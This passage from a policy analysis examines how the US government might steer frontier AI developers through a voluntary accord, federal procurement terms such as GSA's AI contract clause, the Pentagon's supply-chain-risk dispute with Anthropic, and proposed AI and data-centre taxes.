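The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force led, Stan reports, by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

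The order of these steps is a little strange, because the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards that the auditor will presumably check. The company can also choose its auditor, and the audit itself has no deadline. A company could therefore meet every deadline by the end of January before any outsider has assessed its models.

A company that misses a deadline faces no automatic consequence, because the accord creates no regulatory requirement, fine or power to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The White House could criticise a company that dropped out or treat it less favourably in other dealings, but the other signatories have no obvious way to make it comply. The accord does say it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

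Section 5 could give some of the promises legal force. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case, and a state attorney general could use a state law like California's. A company that had merely hired its auditor in March would be much safer. It could argue that the accord describes what companies "should" do, and that the company never told customers the work was complete. The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made its chairman in January 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines.

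## How far does federal purchasing power go?

The federal government also buys from AI companies, and as a customer it can ask for things that it would need a statute to require as a regulator. Agencies spend more than $700 billion a year on contracts, and they can generally choose their suppliers and set the terms of a sale. But the law limits how much those terms can control the rest of a supplier's business, and the largest developers earn most of their money from other customers.

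### What the president can require of contractors

Presidents usually base government-wide conditions on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lawyers call the Procurement Act. Congress passed it to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying and managing property. The Act lets the president issue the policies he considers necessary to carry it out.

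Courts ask whether a contract condition has a "reasonably close nexus", or link, to economy and efficiency in purchasing. For decades this test was easy to pass. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let President Carter deny large contracts to companies that exceeded his voluntary limits on wages and prices, because lower inflation would reduce what the government paid. In 2003 the same court let President George W. Bush make contractors post notices telling workers they did not have to join a union, though the judges admitted that the link to efficiency might seem weak.

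In September 2021 President Biden ordered contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and the challenges to that order led courts to read the Act more narrowly. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the order. They objected that it dealt with workers' health rather than government purchases, and that the administration's reasoning would let a president impose almost any rule that made workers more productive. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld the order, but the court withdrew that ruling after Biden revoked the requirement.

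Judges also split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Tenth Circuit upheld it in 2024, and the Fifth Circuit did so in 2025. Between those rulings, the Ninth Circuit held that it exceeded his authority because the Act's reference to economy and efficiency describes a purpose and does not itself grant power. A president who put a broad condition on AI developers might therefore win in Texas but lose in California, where most of the developers have their headquarters.

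Suppose a president requires every developer that sells a model to the government to test that model for security flaws. The requirement is clearly linked to purchasing, because the government would otherwise pay for a product that might leak its data. Now suppose he requires the same developers to get outside approval before training any large model, even one they will never sell to an agency. He could argue that careful companies are more reliable suppliers, but this closely resembles the argument about healthy workers. A court that rejected the vaccine order would probably reject this one too.

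Congress can go further. A 2018 statute generally forbids agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, even if the company uses it only for other customers. If Congress wrote a similar rule on AI safety, challengers could no longer argue that the rule exceeded the president's authority under the Procurement Act, though they could still raise constitutional objections.

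### Speech outside the contract

AI companies publish research and argue about policy, and their models produce text, so conditions on their federal contracts can raise free-speech problems. The main precedent is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), or AOSI. Congress had funded groups that fought HIV/AIDS abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the government may decide which activities its money pays for, but may not use that money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. The Court struck down the condition because a group could not profess opposition to prostitution in its federal work and then stay neutral in its private work.

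An agency can therefore commission a chatbot that avoids political opinions, much as it can commission a leaflet without any. The government would find it much harder to defend requiring the same of the developer's public chatbot, although courts haven't settled how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech. The company's own statements have clearer protection. In a 1996 case about a rubbish collector in Kansas, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for criticising officials. The same principle became important to a frontier developer in 2026.

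### The budget office's memos

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to use and buy AI. Its memos bind the agencies and reach companies through contract terms.

OMB issued two of its main memos on AI in April 2025. M-25-21, on using AI, requires agencies to test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their effects and keep monitoring them. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22, on buying AI, directs agencies to favour American products and to make sure they can move their data to another supplier. Contracts must also bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. M-25-22 does not cover national security systems.

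M-26-04, a December 2025 memo, implements President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be a neutral tool that does not favour ideological dogmas. Under the memo, agencies must put these principles into contracts and collect documents from vendors, including the acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and limitations.

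An agency can at least partly test a model's truthfulness by checking its answers against known facts, but neutrality is much harder to test because people disagree about what a neutral answer on affirmative action would be. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

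### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA had to turn these policies into contract language, and its position changed considerably in seven months. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected GSA to use its clause, 552.239-7001, in contracts that the whole government buys from, which would extend the clause's reach beyond GSA's own purchases.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on 6 March, would have given agencies a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have prohibited the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights.

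Under that exception in the March draft, developers could have kept refusals trained into a model, but would have had to remove any filter running alongside it, or any usage policy for customers, that blocked lawful government work. An agency and a vendor could also have negotiated a narrower licence for a particular order.

Federal agencies had a practical reason to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A filter meant to stop the public from asking about pathogens can easily get in the way of an agency that studies them. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem, so a broad ban on vendor restrictions was not the only solution.

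The March draft also banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled. This was very broad, since software built in the United States often includes open-source parts from elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA relaxed the ban in its draft of 17 June. Contractors would have had to "maximize" their use of American models free of foreign control, but could have used incidental foreign components that created no security risk. The June draft also limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract.

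The June draft created new problems with flow-down. It had a separate companion clause for each of four supply-chain roles, so a contractor would have had to work out which role each of its suppliers played. The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, called the obligations for developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). A contractor that downloads a model from the internet may have no agreement with its developer and no way to get one. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

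GSA planned to add the final clause, in force since 19 October, to its main multiple-vendor contracts on 6 November. The versions compare as follows:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government use | Any lawful purpose; no refusals based on vendor policy | Only the purposes of the contract | Clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | "Maximize" American models; some foreign components allowed | Foreign-control terms remain, with exceptions for some open software |
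| Open models | No separate rule | Open-source components allowed if they create no security or control risk | No flow-down of foreign-control terms for fully open models or open-source components; no such exception for open-weight models |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate terms for four supply-chain roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles", mentioning diversity, equity and inclusion | Principles kept, without that mention | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity; documents about the principles on request |

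The exception for open models is narrow. A model is fully open only if its developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, and hardly any leading developers do that. Most models that people call open, including the strongest Chinese ones, are open-weight models under GSA's definitions. A contractor that builds on an open-weight model is still subject to the terms on foreign control.

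GSA also reduced how much a contractor could owe if the government ended its contract because its system broke the neutrality principles. In March, GSA proposed that the contractor pay all reasonable costs of removing the system. The final clause caps those costs at 25% of the affected order, according to Will.

### Whom the final clause binds

The clause applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. Covered products include chatbots, AI agents and document software. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the clause as "self-deleting" because it drops out of the contract if the contractor uses the model only internally. It also drops out if the contract does not require the product's AI features, the government does not use them, and no government data passes through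 them.

The clause generally does not apply when a consulting firm's staff use a chatbot on the firm's own systems to help draft a report for an agency. It does apply if the firm sells the agency a chatbot, and it then also covers any subcontractor that handles the data, including a developer that runs the model on its own servers and receives the agency's prompts.

A developer that never sees government data is probably not a subcontractor under the clause, because a subcontractor must process, transmit or handle that data. If a cloud company hosts its own copy of the model and the developer has no access to the prompts, the developer seems to fall outside the definition, even though it made the model. The contractor would still be responsible for the product and would need to learn enough about the model to comply with the clause. The developer might then have to answer a customer's questions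 but would owe the government nothing directly.

The clause mainly sets rules about data for the companies it covers. Its definition of government data extends to records that reveal how an agency works, such as a pattern of searches that shows what its investigators are interested in. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had criticised the earlier drafts, said the final terms laid "a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data".

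Some contract terms concern safety. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. The government may also run automated tests for safety and bias, and suspend the model at any time. These terms protect the government as a user, because they apply to the system it has bought.

Federal contract terms address training in only a few places. The clause requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model for accuracy and objectivity, and the government's limits on the use of its data keep that data out of commercial training. But the terms do not require a developer to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, report a large training run, or protect the weights of a model it has not sold. The clause would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI prototype involved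 in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because no agency had bought it.

GSA could try to add such duties. A testing requirement for the model an agency is buying would probably be lawful. A condition covering everything the developer does would be more ambitious, and a developer might refuse it.

### When a company would turn the government down

A company should accept a company-wide condition only if the profit from its federal sales, plus any other benefit of having the government as a customer, is greater than the cost of the condition. In symbols, the company accepts if *mF* + *B* > *C*, where *F* is federal sales, *m* is the profit margin on those sales, *B* is the other benefits and *C* is the cost of the condition.

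Suppose a firm has $60 billion in annual revenue, of which $300 million, or 0.5%, comes from the federal government. At a 30% profit margin, its federal sales earn it $90 million a year. Now suppose the government will buy only from developers that let outsiders test every model before internal use, and the testing and delays would cost this firm 1% of its revenue, or $600 million a year. Unless agreeing brought other benefits, it would leave the firm $510 million a year worse off than giving up the federal contracts.

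The company would pay at most $90 million, or 0.15% of its revenue, to keep its federal sales. Even if those sales were all profit, the limit would be 0.5% of revenue.

A smaller contractor would decide differently. If a company earns the same $300 million from the government but has only $400 million in total revenue, a condition that costs 1% of revenue would cost it $4 million, far less than the $300 million it would lose by refusing. Purchasing conditions therefore have the most influence on companies that depend on government revenue, and the largest frontier developers do not depend on it.

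The cost also depends on whether a developer can make a separate version for the government. If the $60 billion firm could comply by changing only that version, for $20 million, it would accept and still make $70 million. Purchasing conditions are therefore a good way for an agency to get a safer product, but they do little to make the public's version safer, because the developer can leave that version unchanged.

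The other benefits can be large. Government approval may reassure banks and hospitals, and a developer may learn things from classified work that it cannot learn elsewhere. A company may also want to stay on good terms with officials who control export approvals. These benefits would have to be worth more than $510 million a year to change the $60 billion firm's decision, which is possible for a company of that size.

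The government can also threaten the firm's sales to other customers. Suppose it told its contractors to stop doing business with the firm, and those contractors provided 10% of the firm's revenue. The firm would risk losing $6 billion in sales and, at the same margin, $1.8 billion in profit. That is 20 times what it earned from the government directly, and three times the cost of the testing condition. In February 2026 the government threatened Anthropic in this way, although it wanted the company to drop restrictions rather than add safeguards.

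### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy for the department forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without human control.

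In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The department held that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses a tool it has bought. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a required term in all the department's AI contracts.

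Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

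On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company under two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Section 4713 of the procurement code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agency heads exclude risky products from their supply chains. Within days, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude.

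The justification came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the department would have to depend on a "black box" under a hostile company's control. He complained that Anthropic had wanted a role in approving operations, and later explained that its leaders had suggested officials call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. Michael also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

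Negotiations continued nevertheless. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March because Congress sends disputes under section 4713 straight to the D.C. Circuit. The California court blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April, a D.C. Circuit panel declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. In its order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the panel traced the dispute to Anthropic's refusal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges compared a "relatively contained risk of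 financial harm to a single private company" with court interference in military technology during a war.

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August, almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

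Lin held that the government had really acted to punish Anthropic for its criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and that it should have given the company a chance to respond first. She also found that section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government's own conduct counted against it, because it had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and it later discussed using the company's new Mythos model. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

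Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit, thought she gave too little weight to the military's practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who might need Claude for an unforeseen purpose would reasonably want to be sure the contract allows it. This is a strong reason to buy a different model, but a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

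The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk in continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors. In his view, weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, and Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

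The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Section 4713 refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, while section 3252 refers to "an adversary", so a supplier can more easily be a risk under section 4713 without being an enemy. The actions before the courts also differed, since Lin was ruling on the president's government-wide ban and the contractor boycott as well as a formal designation. The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the statutory wording can't explain.

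As the rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. It cannot enforce the wider boycott, which had increased its leverage the most. In the earlier calculation, the government can therefore withhold only its own purchases and some related sales, not the supplier's whole trade with defence companies. Even the narrower exclusion can be expensive. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

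Neither case is necessarily over. The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, according to Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also says the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that section 4713 requires. It warned that other American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

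The full court had not announced by 20 November whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, since the court turns down most requests for rehearing.

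### A customer whose demands change

The dispute complicates the case for making AI safer through purchasing. The Pentagon used its power as a customer to ask for fewer restrictions, and an agency that wanted more safeguards would rely on much the same power. A future defence secretary could require every supplier to forbid autonomous killing, and a developer that objected would likewise have to accept the term or lose the contract.

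Demands can also change quickly, without a vote in Congress. The Biden administration issued its own memos on using and buying AI in 2024, with more emphasis on risks to people's rights and safety. The Trump administration replaced them in April 2025, less than three months after taking office. GSA wrote "any lawful Government purpose" into its draft in March 2026 and had dropped it by June.

The final GSA clause gives officials considerable discretion. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor fixed a performance problem, but the final clause lets the government suspend one at any time. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says could mean very different things to different people. Anex-Ries warns that an agency could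 interpret the accuracy terms broadly to push a political agenda, although he thinks the shorter final text makes this less likely. An administration worried about cyberattacks could use the same testing power to check models for dangerous hacking abilities.

Developers can cope with changing federal demands by keeping a separate model for government use. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, which had fewer restrictions than the commercial version. With separate models, the safeguards the government asks for don't reach the public, whether they are weaker or stronger than the commercial ones.

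Congress could make the government's demands more stable by setting minimum safety terms for every AI contract, which a new administration could not remove without Congress. Congress could also limit exclusions to suppliers that show signs of hostile intent, which would settle the main statutory dispute in the Anthropic case. Without such a law, developers that accept an administration's terms will tend to win business from those that refuse. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon.

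## What can the tax code do?

Tax law applies to companies whether or not they do business with the government, so Congress could use it to reach a developer that would turn down a federal contract. Congress can use the tax code to charge companies for the harm they cause, reward them for taking precautions, or require them to give the government information. The AI tax bills of 2026 do a little of all three, but their main aims are to raise money for workers or reduce the strain that data centres put on their neighbours. None of the main bills would require a developer to test a model.

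### Charging for harm

Economists call a tax on harm a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. The tax should equal the harm done by one more unit of the activity. Suppose each extra megawatt-hour of electricity that a data centre uses causes $20 of harm through pollution. With a $20 tax, the operator will cut a megawatt-hour whenever doing so costs less than $20, and otherwise keep using it. The government doesn't need to know which cuts are cheap, because the tax gives the operator a reason to find them.

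Taxing an activity works best when its harm is easy to measure and rises steadily with the activity, as it roughly does with a data centre's use of power and water. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) mentions one such proposal, an excise tax on the energy that data centres use.

For a rare catastrophe, a corrective tax has an advantage over liability because the government collects the money before a disaster can bankrupt the company. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of $100 billion in harm is an expected loss of $100 million a year, which a large developer could pay. But nobody knows the real chance. If reasonable estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the right tax could be anywhere from $1 billion to $1 million a year.

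The government also needs a measurable quantity to tax. It can tax computing power or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), but neither is a good measure of danger. Two developers that use the same amount of computing power would pay the same tax even if one guarded its models much better. Safety testing also uses computing power, so a tax on all computing power would make testing more expensive.

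The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that a limit can work better than a tax when harm rises steeply past a certain point. That is a reason to prefer a rule to a tax for the most dangerous AI capabilities. If a pollution tax turns out too low, Congress can raise it the next year, but raising a tax on AI would be little help after a catastrophe.

### Taxes on AI companies

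Representative Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August 2026 in response to fears of mass layoffs. Companies would pay the higher of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would create jobs in fields such as housing construction and child care.

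A developer would generally owe this tax whether or not its model had put anyone out of work. Open-weight models are the exception. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that the company deploying such a model would pay, and only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to work out why a company employs fewer people, which is difficult.

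It is less clear whether the tax would apply to internal deployment. Casar's office describes a tax on the tokens that companies sell, while PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, describes a tax on tokens processed. If the tax covers all the tokens a model processes, a developer that keeps its best model for its own use would still owe it, unless the bill's exclusion for some research applied.

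Senator Ron Wyden's plan for data centres deals with internal use more directly. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee, outlined a "low single-digit" tax on the receipts of data-centre operators. A company that runs its own data centre and uses all the computing itself has no receipts to tax. For the largest operators and customers, the proposal would therefore calculate a minimum from the costs of equipment, wages and electricity plus a profit margin, and tax that if it exceeded actual receipts. This would make computing for training and internal deployment more expensive, but the tax would be the same however careful the developer was.

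A low tax rate on receipts can amount to a high rate on profit. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation calculate that a 4% tax on receipts would take 40% of net income from a company with a 10% profit margin and 200% from one with a 2% margin.

Senator Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts pay a tax in newly issued shares, until the government held half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million. The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics, as well as models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Treasury would adjust that threshold every year as training became more efficient, so it could fall, unlike the FRONTIER Act's.

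An independent commission would vote the shares and place representatives on company boards. They would have to promote several goals, including public safety, even if that reduced profit. None of the other tax proposals would give the government this kind of say over how a developer trains and uses its models. But the commission could not use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, so it probably could not make them all slow down together. The government would also have a financial interest in the companies' growth, because the fund would finance public services and direct payments to Americans.

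Senator Mark Kelly's bill would raise money for workers in a more conventional way. It would tax digital advertising, AI usage and AI companies' "excess profits", according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* describes Kelly's earlier plan for the AI Horizon Fund as a departure from Democratic proposals to regulate how companies develop models.

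The main tax proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Rate and base | Exemptions | Main concern | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) | Higher of 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue | Some research and nonprofit uses | Jobs | Referred to two House committees, August |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund bill | Taxes on digital advertising, AI usage and excess profits | Aimed only at the largest technology companies | Jobs | Introduced in September; no co-sponsors then |
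| Sanders's bill (S. 4825) | Half of each company's equity | AI receipts of $200 million or less | Sharing wealth; some public control | Referred to Senate Finance Committee, June |
| Wyden's data-centre package | Low single-digit tax on receipts, as outlined in August; loss of several tax breaks | Small local operators; small in-house IT departments; pre-2024 equipment, except for the largest companies | Revenue for workers and communities | Discussion draft, 23 October |
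| Warner's data-centre bill | Loss of bonus depreciation | Buildings with a high environmental rating | Energy and water | Introduced in July |
| AI Workforce Training Act (H.R. 7576) | Tax credit for 30% of AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee | No credit for costs that earn another tax benefit | Jobs | Referred to House Ways and Means Committee |

### Rewarding precautions

Senator Mark Warner's data-centre bill would attach a condition to bonus depreciation, a tax break that lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it starts using it, instead of over several years. Under the bill, described in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), an AI data centre would get this benefit only if it earned a Gold or Platinum rating from LEED, a private certification scheme for green buildings. A companion bill would deny the benefit to all AI data centres for five years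 and spend the added tax revenue on retraining workers.

Congress could replace the environmental rating with a safety audit, but Warner hasn't proposed this. He addresses frontier models in a separate, non-tax bill, under which the National Security Agency would run mandatory tests before release.

Losing bonus depreciation costs a company less than it might seem, because the company still gets the deductions later. Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's condition would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, almost all of it in the first six. In the last three years, the government would collect slightly less than under current law.

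Research spending gets a similar tax break. The 2025 tax law let companies deduct the full cost of domestic research immediately, as the Tech Oversight Project's *Trump’s Tax Bill Gave Huge Handouts to Big Tech* (2025) describes. Wyden's draft would remove a related benefit, the research credit, for data centres, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). None of the main proposals makes either benefit depend on safety.

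Suppose Congress attached a safety condition to the research deduction. A profitable company that spends $1 billion on research saves $210 million in tax at the 21% corporate rate. If it failed the condition and had to spread the deduction over five years, as the law required before 2025, it would save the same amount, but later. At an 8% annual return, the delay would cost it about $36 million. It would therefore meet the condition if doing so cost $20 million, but not if it cost $80 million.

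This already weak incentive would have little effect on the developers that matter most here. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A deduction or credit would not reduce their tax this year, although they can generally save it for use against future profits. Congress could fix this by paying the credit in cash, or by giving a rebate on an excise tax that companies owe even when they lose money.

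A developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing would owe $200 million under a 2% excise tax on that spending. A 25% rebate for audited companies would save it $50 million, so it would buy an audit that costs $20 million and come out $30 million ahead. But if the rebate required an $80 million precaution, such as much stronger security for its model weights, the developer would lose $30 million by taking it and would rather pay the full tax. The rebate would have to exceed 40% for the precaution to save the developer money.

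Smaller developers would respond less to the rebate. A 25% rebate on a 2% tax is worth 0.5% of computing costs, so a $20 million audit pays for itself only if the developer spends more than $4 billion a year on computing. A company that had found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would have little reason to get an audit.

### Information from tax returns

Taxes also give the government information. To collect a token tax, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would need to know roughly how much each company's models were used. Wyden's minimum tax would require similar figures on equipment and electricity. Sanders's bill would make business customers whose purchases exceed roughly $30 million a year report what they bought and from whom. The IRS could compare those reports with the sellers' returns, much as it checks workers' returns against their employers' reports.

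These figures could help the government notice a company with far more computing than officials realised. They would not show what a model could do or whether it had escaped from a test. Annual returns would usually arrive after a training run had ended. Federal law also keeps tax returns confidential, so the IRS generally couldn't share them with CAISI unless Congress made an exception.

### When a tax is really a penalty

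Congress has broad power to tax, but the Supreme Court has sometimes ruled that a charge called a tax was really a punishment. The *Child Labor Tax Case* (1922) concerned a 10% tax on the annual profits of factories and mines that employed children below certain ages. A company owed the full amount even if it had employed only one child for one day, but owed nothing if it hadn't known the child was too young. Labor Department officials could inspect the workplaces. The Court concluded that Congress was punishing employers for breaking a rule, and struck the tax down.

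In *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), the Court upheld a $200 annual tax on dealers in machine guns and certain other weapons. The tax raised some revenue, and the justices declined to ask whether Congress had meant to discourage the trade.

The Court gave its most useful modern test in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which concerned the payment that the Affordable Care Act required from most people without health insurance. It upheld the payment as a tax by five votes to four. Most people would owe much less than the price of insurance, the IRS would collect the payment in the usual way, and people would owe it whether or not they had meant to do wrong. People who paid instead of buying insurance had broken no law.

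A 2% tax on computing with a rebate for audited companies should pass this test easily. A charge of half a developer's annual revenue for knowingly releasing one untested model would look much more like the child labour tax. Shareholders would probably object to Sanders's bill on different grounds, arguing that taking half a company's equity is an unconstitutional seizure of property.

The distinction between a tax and a penalty matters less for AI than it did for child labour. In 1922 the Supreme Court didn't let Congress regulate child labour in factories directly, so the child labour law could be upheld only as a tax. Congress can now regulate frontier developers through its power over interstate commerce, so a court could uphold a heavy charge as an ordinary fine.

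### Passing a tax with a simple majority

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Tax and spending bills can avoid this through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in each chamber, as Deloitte has noted. Republicans used it for the 2025 tax law. Both chambers must first pass a budget resolution telling their committees what to change, and the president can veto the final bill.

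The Byrd rule limits what such a bill can contain. Senators can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its real purpose. They can also object to one that adds to the deficit after the period the bill covers, usually ten years, unless savings elsewhere in the same part of the bill offset it. Senators normally follow the advice of their parliamentarian, an expert on procedure, and need 60 votes to waive the rule.

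A tax on computing would probably qualify for reconciliation, but an order to test every frontier model would not. A rebate for audited companies falls in between, though the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is a good precedent. That act passed through reconciliation and made many clean-energy tax credits five times larger for companies that met wage and apprenticeship standards. Detailed rules on how auditors should test a model would be more open to objection.

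The failed 2025 attempt to tie states' broadband money to a pause in AI regulation took this route. Senate Republicans added the broadband condition hoping to satisfy the Byrd rule, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Gabriel Weil called the funding "a fig leaf" and expected the parliamentarian to reject the provision. She eventually allowed a version, which the Senate removed. Clever drafting can therefore get a regulatory policy past the Byrd rule, but the policy still needs majority support.

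The sponsors of the new AI taxes don't have a majority in Congress. All are Democrats except Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them. Reconciliation would help them mainly if Democrats controlled both chambers, and even then President Trump could veto the bill.

### Who would pay, and who could avoid it

A tax can reach any company with US tax liability, including a frontier developer that sells nothing to the government. The IRS can already demand records, impose penalties and seize assets.

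Companies could avoid a tax on American data centres by using computing abroad, and Lautz and colleagues warn that broader AI investment might move abroad too. Wyden's staff put off deciding how to treat foreign data centres, but they would tax services that data centres in space sell to American customers. Sanders's bill has rules against companies that move their legal home abroad while keeping mostly the same owners. A tax on sales to Americans would be harder to avoid than one on computing, but it would not cover a model that a developer used only internally.

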